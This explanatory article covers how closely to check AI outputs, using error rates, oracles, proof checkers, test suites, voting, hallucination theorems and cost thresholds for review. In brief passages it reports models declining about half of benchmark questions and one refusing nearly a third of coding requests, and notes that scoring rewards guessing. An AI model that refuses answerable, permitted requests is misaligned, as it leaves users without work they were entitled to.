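# How much to check AI outputs: stakes, error rates, and when proof checkers and tests can replace human review

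## What it means to check an AI's output

AI models write text, computer code and mathematical proofs, and some of what they write is wrong. Anyone using an output must decide how closely to check it first. Close reading by a person takes time, sometimes more than the output is worth, but using everything unread lets the errors through. The applied mathematician John D. Cook, in *Automation and Validation* (2025), observes that an AI that is right 90 percent of the time could be very valuable, provided someone can tell which 10 percent is wrong. A computer program can find the errors in some outputs, but others need a person, and a few can't be checked by anyone with reasonable effort.

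### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text (strictly, every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives a simplified example with only four candidate words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to pick the next word. A user's prompt is the start of a text, and the answer is its continuation.

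Two runs of the same request are therefore two series of draws, and they can come out differently. A setting called temperature controls how much. The model first computes a score $u_i$ for each token $i$, and the system turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature. The word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at $\tau = 1$, 0.59 at 0.5, and 0.95 at 0.1. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the system picks the most likely token every time, which should produce the same text on every run. Jurafsky and Martin note that text made this way tends to be generic and repetitive, so most systems sample.

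A model's text can vary even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a version of Qwen3, a Chinese open model, at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of the additions can change the sum, and the server's order depended on how many other requests it was handling. When the engineers kept the order the same, all 1,000 texts were identical. Users of commercial models often cannot choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku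 5.5, a model from October 2026.

Answers can vary without being wrong. If an AI gives someone's birthplace as Queens one time and New York City the next, both answers can be right, because Queens is part of New York City. A consistent answer can also be wrong. If the wrong one-word answers to a question have a combined probability of 2 percent, sampling will give a wrong answer about 20 times in 1,000. Always choosing the most likely word removes those errors, but on a question where the most likely word is wrong, it gives the wrong answer every time.

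### Error rates before and after a check

The *error rate* of a system is the share of its outputs, on a stated kind of task, that are wrong. The task must be stated because a model that is rarely wrong in arithmetic may often be wrong in legal citations. The *stakes* are the loss that results if someone accepts and uses a wrong output. Cook contrasts a recommendation engine, where an occasional bad suggestion loses a few sales, with software that keeps aircraft from colliding.

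A *check* is any procedure, human or automatic, that accepts or rejects an output. It can go wrong in two ways. In an example from *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), rejecting "The capital of France is Paris" is a *false rejection*, and accepting "The capital of France is London" is a *false acceptance*.

Take 1,000 outputs of which 20 are wrong, and an imperfect check that catches 18 of the 20 but also turns down 49 of the 980 correct ones:

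| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 931 | 49 (false rejections) | 980 |
| Wrong outputs | 2 (false acceptances) | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 933 | 67 | 1,000 |

The check reduced the share of wrong outputs from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent, or 2 of the 933 accepted outputs. The share of accepted outputs that are still wrong after checking is called the *residual error rate*, and it is the figure that matters to whoever uses them. The check also rejected 67 outputs, which somebody must redo or look at again, even though nearly three quarters of them were correct.

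The residual error rate depends on the system as well as on the check. If $e$ is the error rate, $a$ the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts and $b$ the share of correct outputs that it rejects, then

$$\text{residual error rate} = \frac{e\,a}{e\,a + (1-e)(1-b)}$$

If a worse system produces 200 wrong outputs in 1,000, the same check accepts 20 of them along with 760 correct outputs. The residual error rate is then 2.6 percent, higher than the better system's rate with no check. So a claim that a check "catches 90 percent of errors" means little unless the reader also knows how many of the outputs were wrong to begin with. A coin toss is also a check in the sense used here. Applied to the better system, it would accept about 490 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, leaving the error rate at 2 percent.

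Overall accuracy is also misleading. The check in the table gives the right verdict 949 times in 1,000, but accepting every output would be right 980 times. Davidson and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the accuracy of the best blanket verdict (accepting everything or rejecting everything) from the checker's accuracy. The check in the table scores below zero on this measure. It may still be well worth running, because the measure treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and accepting a wrong output is often far worse than redoing a correct one.

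To fill in such a table, someone has to know which 20 outputs are wrong. In software testing, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct is called an *oracle*. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains the idea with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900, and checking that answer requires a rule from outside the function: a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. For most real programs, the right answers aren't available in advance, so testers use a *partial oracle*, which decides only some aspects of correctness. For example, a tester could require every year the function calls a leap year to be divisible by 4. This check would catch a function that accepts 2023 but miss one that accepts 1900, which is divisible by 4.

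Mughal and Bilal recommend asking what one would cite to defend any oracle's verdict. It might be a written specification (a precise statement of what the program must do), a second program that someone else wrote, a person's judgement, or only what a language model absorbed in training. An oracle based on the existing code will detect later changes, but it will pass any bug the code already has. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models, and in just over half of them the verdict was not based on a specification.

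### A summary, a pay function and a proof

Three outputs show how much the stakes and the available oracles can differ.

A model turns the transcript of an hour-long committee meeting into a one-page summary, which gives a deadline as 12 March when the chair said 21 March. Usually this leads to a puzzled email and a correction, but the consequences are worse if someone acts on the wrong date before anyone who attended has read the summary. Anyone who was at the meeting or goes back to the recording can detect the error. A program could confirm that every name in the summary is on the attendance list, but this partial check would miss the wrong deadline.

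The second output is a function that computes a week's pay from the hours worked and the hourly rate, with every hour beyond 40 paid at one and a half times the rate. For 45 hours at 20 dollars, it should return 40 × 20 + 5 × 30 = 950 dollars. If the model's version applies the higher rate to all the hours once the total passes 40, it returns 1,350 dollars. If it drops fractions of an hour, someone who worked 45.5 hours gets 950 dollars instead of 965. Either fault recurs on every payslip it affects until someone notices. Running the function on 45 hours would expose the first fault but not the second. Comparing its results with those of an older payroll program that handles fractions correctly would expose both, if the company still has one. People may also disagree about the right answer. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that one engineer's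 or user's oracle may differ from another's, and an employer and an employee could easily disagree over whether a paid lunch break counts towards the 40 hours.

Last, a model writes a thirty-page proof of a new theorem. If one step does not follow, the proof fails to establish the theorem, even if the other pages are sound and the theorem is true, whereas a summary with one wrong date is still mostly useful. The error harms whoever builds on the result, such as mathematicians whose later papers assume it, or engineers if a security argument depends on it. A specialist might find the error after days or weeks of reading. Software can also find it, once someone has rewritten the proof in a language the software can process.

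### When checking is easier than producing

Checking is most worthwhile when it takes much less work than producing the output, as it often does. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives the example of a sudoku. Solving one means trying many candidates against the constraints, but checking a filled grid only means looking for repeated digits in 27 rows, columns and boxes. Similarly, factoring 8,051 into two whole numbers greater than 1 takes some trial and error, but checking that 83 and 97 are correct takes one multiplication. Cook calls this kind of evidence a certificate, which lets someone confirm a result with far less effort than it took to find.

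*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks without exact answers, attributes the difference between producing and checking a solution to search. Any check can be used to produce solutions by testing candidates until one passes, but producing is harder because of the time it takes to go through the candidates. Whether some clever method can always avoid that long search is the P versus NP question, an open problem in computer science. The comparison gives limited reassurance, though, because NP by definition includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check, which leaves out the tasks where checking is hard.

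Many outputs take at least as much work to check as to produce. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers more or less requires adding them again. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. The advice in a strategy memo may look sensible to every reader, but the company will learn how it turned out only after following it, and will never see what the alternative would have brought. To check a summary of a document that nobody has read, the checker has to read the document, which is the work people order summaries to avoid.

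In mathematics, checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of naming two graphs (networks of points and lines) that differ in structure. Producing a pair is trivial, since any two graphs with different numbers of lines will do. Judging an arbitrary pair can be very hard, because two large graphs can look different but have the same structure. The checker can't choose an easy pair as the producer can, and must judge whichever pair is submitted.

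Preparation can make a hard-to-check task easy to check. Wei mentions answer keys for competition problems and ready-made test cases for code, which take effort to prepare once and then make each later check easy. Sitting through the committee meeting is preparation in the same sense, so someone who was there can check the summary in two minutes, while an absent colleague needs an hour.

Language models are often better at checking answers than producing them. Davidson and colleagues trained eight freely available models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and found that the models learned to confirm a fact before they could supply it. But when the researchers changed the answer in the training text, the models produced only the new answer while still confirming the old one as well, which for a checker is a false acceptance. In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025)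 had three models grade the steps of their own solutions to open-ended problems. Except on a few problems, each model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This result is modest, because a grader that accepted every step would score exactly the share of correct steps, and one that rejected every step would score higher than that share whenever fewer than half the steps were correct.

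### Proof checkers, test suites and human readers

A proof checker is part of a *proof assistant*, software such as Lean or Rocq in which people or AI models write proofs that a computer can check step by step. The author enters a *formal statement*, the theorem's claim written in the software's own language, and then the proof. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows. This establishes that the formal statement is proved, but not that it matches what the mathematician meant. Cook thinks a bug in Rocq's kernel is very unlikely, and that it is far more likely that someone has set out to prove the wrong thing. The method also works for code. One can prove that the pay function meets a specification, but must then check whether the specification treats lunch breaks correctly. Cook describes such proofs as so tedious and expensive to write by hand that they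 seldom make economic sense, but that changes if an AI can write the proof along with the result.

A *test suite* is a set of programs that run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. For the pay function, it might try 0, 38, 40 and 45 hours. Writing these tests requires someone who knows the right pay in those four cases, but not a specification of the whole function. The suite runs in moments each time the code changes. A pass shows that the function is right on those inputs, but this suite would miss the lost half hour because it doesn't test 45.5. If the tester works out an expected value wrongly, the suite will reject a correct function.

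A person can check any of the three outputs, and human review is the only check that covers the whole content of the meeting summary. A person can also notice problems that a proof checker or test suite can't detect, such as an accurate summary that leaves out the decision everyone was waiting for. But people differ in reading speed and knowledge, and they get tired. They are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and fluent, well-organised writing can make an error such as a wrong date easier to miss.

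## Why accurate AI systems still make some errors

Two systems with the same error rate can need very different checks. Suppose two systems each get 2 percent of 1,000 questions wrong. One has a 2 percent chance of getting any question wrong, and usually answers correctly when asked again. The other gives the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions every time. Asking every question twice and comparing the answers would expose nearly all of the first system's errors but none of the second's.

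Setting the temperature to zero makes a system more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that about 5.5 percent of repeated runs of safety prompts failed at temperature zero, and that no temperature setting eliminated the failures.

### Random and systematic errors in current models

To separate random errors from consistent ones, researchers give a model the same task several times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and ran each prompt six times per model. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single run and had a 97.5 percent chance of being right on all four of four runs. If its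 errors fell on prompts at random, the second figure would be 0.978⁴, or 91.5 percent. The actual figure is higher because when the model failed a prompt, it usually failed it every time.

The pattern is similar but less extreme on harder work. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of its audit tasks, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave them 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. The last column of the table below is the single-run figure raised to the power of the number of runs.

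| Task and model | Runs | Right on one run | Right on every run | Expected if errors fell at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts, GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| Audit tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| Audit tasks, Kimi K3 | 8 | 29% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Business tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.002% |

Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, is closer to the erratic system. It succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 93.9 percent of the business tasks, but succeeded every time on only 17.6 percent. Someone could finish most of the tasks by rerunning it until an attempt succeeded, but only if they had a reliable way to check each attempt.

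### Theorems about unavoidable error

Better training reduces both kinds of error, and several theorems are about whether it could eliminate them. These theorems mainly cover *hallucinations*, which are plausible but false statements.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves the most general result, which is also the least informative about practice. The paper treats a model as a computer program that always produces an answer, and the truth as a function $f$ that gives the one correct answer to every input. It proves that every such model errs on some computable $f$. The proof lists the models as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and the possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, then defines the correct answer to $s_i$ as something other than what $h_i$ answers, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If the correct answer to $s_i$ is chosen to differ from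 the answers of all the models $h_0$ through $h_i$, each model makes infinitely many errors. A program can compute $f$ by running the models and choosing a different answer, provided that a program can also generate the list. A program can do so for the models that run within a polynomial time limit, which include every current one.

The same argument applies to pocket calculators, but they are right about every sum that fits on the display. Xu and colleagues construct $f$ to contradict the programs on the list, and people may never ask the questions on which it does so. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection precise. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million characters long, and almost nobody asks one. The paper proves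 that with enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of error as close to zero as desired. The proof covers deterministic models and does not establish whether anyone could collect that much data.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive an actual rate for a narrower class of models and facts. Their result applies to *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants. It also requires the models to be *calibrated*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real text.

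The facts in question are arbitrary ones, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule would let a model work out. Suppose that half of the lunch reports in the training text describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else. A standard estimate in statistics, due to Good and Turing, is that the chance of the next item being new equals the share of items seen exactly once. So about half of future lunch reports will also be new, and a calibrated model must give unseen lunches about half of its probability. It cannot tell which unseen lunches really happened, and the invented ones vastly outnumber the real ones. Nearly all of that half therefore goes to false statements. The formal bound is

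$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $M$ is the share of facts seen exactly once, $F$ the number of true facts, $H$ the number of possible false ones and $n$ the number of training documents. It holds for at least 99 percent of possible training sets, if the documents are independent samples with at most one such fact each, none of them false, and if no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the rest.

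Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They find no statistical reason for a model to be wrong about facts that appear many times in its training text, such as the titles of published articles, or about facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Consistent with this, Gubailovsky's *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, a Russian magazine article about a Stanford study, reports that the newest models almost never cite nonexistent works.

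Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to errors of every kind by comparing two tasks: generating a valid statement, and saying whether a given statement is valid. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors. The test for the second task is half valid text and half errors picked at random, and the model classifies a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then its error rate when generating text satisfies

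$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration: it is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability that real text gives them.

Because the test is half valid text and half errors, $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of errors the model accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so a model that accepts 30 percent of all errors must generate those errors more than 30 percent of the time. If the model rejects 10 percent of valid text, calibration means that about 10 percent of its own output also has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. Valid statements with probabilities that low can make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of everything the model generates, so the rest of that 10 percent is errors.

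For example, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. A model with no information about someone's birthday misclassifies about half the test items, which puts the lower bound on its error rate close to 100 percent. Kalai and colleagues see hallucination as no more mysterious than not knowing the answer to a multiple-choice question.

The bound guarantees errors only when $\delta$ is small. It usually is in a base model, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the probabilities of real text. If $\delta$ were large, scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the match, and training tends to find such improvements. Later training can make $\delta$ large, and then the theorem no longer guarantees errors. These bounds also don't predict a particular model's error rate. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns,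 2025) tested the Kalai–Vempala bound and found that treating it as an equation gave coefficients that varied greatly with the model and the data.

### Declining to answer

A system can avoid the errors in the calibration theorems by saying "I don't know" wherever it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues describe a question-and-answer database with a calculator, which says "I don't know" to any question that neither can answer and never hallucinates. Language models do this less dependably. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

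"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucinations partly to how developers score models. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for declining to answer. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 95 percent sure then gains 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points on average by answering, while one that is 80 percent sure loses a point on average.

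Two models that know equally much can have very different error rates if one declines to answer more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8 percent of the test subjects correctly. Llama declined far more often and hallucinated on 30.0 percent, compared with Gemma's 58.7 percent. Of the questions they answered, Llama got 44 percent wrong and Gemma 60 percent. But declining a question the model would have answered correctly does the same harm as a false rejection, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions.

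More reasoning before answering does not reliably help. *HalluHard* (2026) found that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often than the ordinary version, especially on obscure subjects, but the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Models also declined much less in long open-ended answers than in short ones, so a long report may contain guesses that the same model would not have made if asked directly.

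### Errors over many steps

Small error rates add up when a task has many steps. If a system gets each step right with probability 0.999, and the steps are independent, the chance that it gets 1,000 steps right is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99.99 percent of the time has about a 90 percent chance of finishing a 1,000-step task without an error. To raise that chance to 99 percent, the system must fail on only about 1 step in 100,000.

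This calculation relies heavily on errors being independent. Suppose a system always gets the same step of a 1,000-step task wrong and the rest right. It is right on 99.9 percent of steps but never completes the task. Another system that gets every step wrong in one run out of 1,000, and every step right in the others, is also right on 99.9 percent of steps, but it completes the task 99.9 percent of the time. The average error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to performance on long tasks unless we also know how the errors cluster. The calculation also assumes that errors are never corrected, but a programmer who runs the tests after each change can fix a mistake before building on it.

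### Repetition and voting

An AI system can correct its errors without an outside check if it repeats each step and chooses among the answers by vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models solved the puzzle reliably only up to five or six disks.

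Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh request to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. The request contains the current position, the previous move and a strategy to follow, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the request until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability $p$, and the wrong answers all agree (the worst case), then the right answer wins with probability

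$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}$$

With $p = 0.999$, a lead of one vote means accepting the first answer, and the chance of completing the puzzle is almost zero. A lead of two raises that chance to about 35 percent, and a lead of three to about 99.9 percent. Each extra vote cuts the error rate per step by a factor of nearly 1,000, so a task 1,000 times longer needs a lead only about one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER completed all the moves without an error.

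When $p$ is below one half and the wrong answers agree, the formula shows that requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win. If $p$ is 0.4, the right answer has a 23 percent chance of winning with a required lead of three votes, and a 2 percent chance with a lead of ten. Even when $p$ is high on average, it can be low on a particular step, and one such step is enough to ruin a million-step task.

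MAKER nearly ran into this problem. If errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on only one or two of the million steps. Under looser settings, which kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, both were wrong much more often. The system discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because either was a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Even with those answers discarded, one step took 18 rounds of voting.

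The puzzle suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and an ordinary computer program can solve the puzzle without any AI. The method also counted votes together only if the answers matched exactly, which works for "move disk 3 to peg 2" but not for meeting summaries, because two good summaries would almost never have the same wording. MAKER still shows that a long task can succeed despite a small error rate per step, as long as the steps are small and the errors are mostly random.

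For the two systems at the start of this section, a majority vote over three runs would cut the erratic system's errors from 20 in 1,000 to about one but leave the consistent system's at 20. Different models also share many mistakes, so asking several models instead of repeating one may not remove these errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when they came from different companies. Shared mistakes also make models less reliable for checking each other. When a model graded weaker ones against its own answers, it overstated their accuracy because it marked shared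 mistakes as correct.

Sometimes every model gets the same question wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2 percent). A vote can only select an answer that at least one model gave, so no vote among these models could have scored above 94.8 percent. Chen also tried to predict the 5.2 percent figure from how often pairs of models failed together, but got 2.3 percent. The fact that two models rarely fail together is therefore weak evidence about how often a whole panel will.

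### What a clean test record can establish

Since theory does not supply the error rate of a particular system, someone has to measure it. Suppose a system passes $n$ independent trials without an error. If its true error rate is $e$, the chance of such a record is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for $e$ gives a 95 percent upper bound:

$$e \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

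If a system's true error rate were higher than $3/n$, it would complete $n$ trials without an error less than 5 percent of the time. So 300 trials without an error are enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is at most 1 percent. Showing that it is at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them has an error. Aviation authorities require far lower rates than 1 in 10,000 for the worst failures.

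The trials must also resemble the intended use and be independent of each other. Asking one question 30,000 times shows almost nothing about how the system handles other questions. Kelly and colleagues had 3,264 answers from each model, but the prompts came in 136 groups of four close variants, so they based their margins of error on the groups. GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of answering all four prompts in a group correctly four times each was 92.4 percent, give or take 4.3 points. Its error rate on single runs was 2.2 percent, but that rate does not apply to everyday questions because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. People working without a calculator or the web gave wrong answers to 9.2 percent of a sample of the same prompts.

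Somebody must also judge every trial correctly, since each false acceptance makes the measured error rate too low. If a specialist needs an hour per output, 30,000 trials take about 15 years of full-time work. Large tests are practical mainly where a program can do the judging, for instance by looking up whether a software package named in AI-written code exists. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured invented package names in almost 40,000 outputs from each of five models. The models invented between 3.6 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they mentioned, and the lowest rate was about the same as the best model's in a similar study from 2024. But GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rate per output, 2.2 percent, partly because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

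Lowering the error rate reduces the expected loss, but heavy use can still produce many errors. At 1 error in 10,000, a million outputs contain about 100 wrong ones. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) points out that the number of failures rises if output grows faster than the error rate falls, and that human reviewers are especially likely to miss rare errors.

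## How the cost of an error sets the amount of checking

Whether 100 wrong outputs in a million are too many depends on how much harm each one does and how much effort it would take to find it with a check. The standard approach is to compare the effort a check takes with the harm it prevents on average.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose a system's outputs are wrong with probability $p$, and accepting a wrong one causes a loss of $L$ dollars. A check costs $c$ dollars and detects a wrong output with probability $d$. It prevents the loss only if the output is wrong and the check detects this, so on average it saves $p \times d \times L$. It is worth running when

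$$p\,d\,L > c$$

If 1 percent of outputs are wrong and a 20-dollar check finds 90 percent of the errors, the check pays for itself when an error costs more than 20 / (0.01 × 0.9), or about 2,200 dollars. With a better model that is wrong only 0.1 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 22,000 dollars. A company that switches to the better model could stop checking outputs where an error costs 5,000 dollars, but should keep checking those where it costs 50,000.

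The rule leaves out two costs. Someone has to repair each error the check finds, so if a repair costs $R$, finding the error saves only $L - R$. The check may also reject correct outputs. If it rejects 5 percent of them, and each false rejection wastes 200 dollars of a specialist's time, the average check costs about 10 dollars more, which raises the threshold in the first example from 2,200 dollars to about 3,300.

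A check can pass this test and still take so long that using the AI makes no sense. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that an AI tool is worthwhile even if people review everything it does, provided that checking takes much less effort than producing. Copying fields out of documents meets this condition. In work that is mostly judgement, checking a decision takes nearly as much effort as making it, so the tool saves little.

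### Checking everything, nothing or a sample

Factories have long faced the same choice with parts from suppliers. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed that a manufacturer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one, and otherwise inspect none. This is the threshold rule with $d = 1$, since Deming assumed that inspection finds every defect. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his all-or-none rule with examples from his book *Out of the Crisis*.

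In one example, a television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and repairing a television with a bad circuit cost 30 dollars. Testing would have saved money if more than 1 percent of the circuits were bad, but only 0.015 percent were. The company tested them all, which wasted almost 18 dollars on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost 500 dollars to correct later. Checking saved money if more than 0.05 percent of transactions had errors, and 0.1 percent did, so the store did best by checking every transaction.

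Deming's rule is to inspect either all the parts or none, because it treats them as interchangeable. Inspecting any one part has the same expected benefit as inspecting any other, so either all of them are worth inspecting or none are. Inspecting half would bring half the gain, or half the waste, of inspecting them all.

Sampling makes sense when the sample gives information about the rest. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the American standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so the military tested a random sample from each lot and used the result to accept or reject the whole lot. Harold Dodge, who helped develop the method, wrote in 1942 that inspection should increase with the importance of what is inspected and decrease as quality improves. Importance and quality correspond to $L$ and $p$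 in the threshold rule.

Checking a sample is a good way to detect a general failure but a poor way to find isolated errors. Suppose someone checks 30 of 1,000 AI outputs. If a faulty update has raised the error rate to 20 percent, the sample has a 99.9 percent chance of containing a wrong output. If the rate is 1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent, and on average nearly all of the ten wrong outputs are among the 970 left unchecked. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) gives an example with even rarer defects. A supplier delivers 1,000 parts a day, and 3 of the last million were defective. Without inspection, a day's delivery has a 99.6 percent chance of containing no defective parts. Inspecting 510 of the 1,000 parts raises that chance to 99.8 percent.

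Checking nothing is also safe only while the error rate stays the same. SPC for Excel therefore advises companies that have stopped inspecting to keep sampling enough to confirm that the supplier's process is stable. The same advice applies to AI, since a new model version or a different kind of request can suddenly change the error rate.

### How long to keep checking

A person reviewing a contract or a proof can decide how long to check as well as whether to check. Suppose $s$ hours of checking leave a share $e^{-ks}$ of the errors undetected, where $k$ is the reviewer's speed. If $k = 1$, the reviewer finds 63 percent of the errors in the first hour, 63 percent of the remaining errors in the second, and so on. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) takes this assumption from Koopman's search theory of the 1940s, in which an observer looks steadily for something without knowing where it is.

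If $c$ is now the price of an hour, the expected cost of an output is the reviewer's time plus the loss from any error that remains:

$$c\,s + p\,L\,e^{-ks}$$

More checking is worthwhile as long as it reduces the second term by more than it adds to the first. The two effects balance when $c = k\,p\,L\,e^{-ks}$, and solving for $s$ gives

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\ln\!\left(\frac{p\,L\,k}{c}\right)$$

This holds if $pLk$ is greater than $c$. Otherwise, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves, so the best amount is zero. The results below, in dollars, assume an error rate of 1 percent, $k = 1$ and a reviewer who costs 100 dollars an hour.

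| Loss from an error | Best checking time | Cost of checking | Expected loss before checking | Expected loss after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 hours | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 hours | 230 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.6 hours | 461 | 10,000 | 100 |

The checking time grows with the logarithm of the stakes. When the loss is ten times larger, it is worth cutting the undetected errors by another factor of ten, which takes this reviewer 2.3 hours however few errors remain. An output with a hundred times the stakes therefore needs only 4.6 more hours.

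In every row, checking stops when the expected remaining loss is down to 100 dollars, which is $c/k$. The share of outputs that are still wrong is then $c/(kL)$, or 0.1 percent when an error costs 100,000 dollars. This share doesn't depend on the error rate $p$. Lijo points out the odd consequence that a more accurate AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, because a sensible reviewer responds by checking less. Greater AI accuracy improves the finished work only once the AI is so accurate that the reviewer doesn't check at all. If the reviewer can find errors twice as fast, for instance because the AI links each figure to its source, $k$ doubles and half as many errors remain.

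Lijo tested part of this model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short briefs with nine financial figures each and could look up any figure in the original company filing. Its instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and an undetected error as 10 hours, so looking up all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs contained an error. The reviewer checked more when Lijo gave it a higher error rate, but the increase was not gradual, because in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either all nine figures or none. Looking up all nine also caught every planted error, whereas in the formula some errors always remain. The exponential curve is a poor description of this kind of task because a short list can be checked completely.

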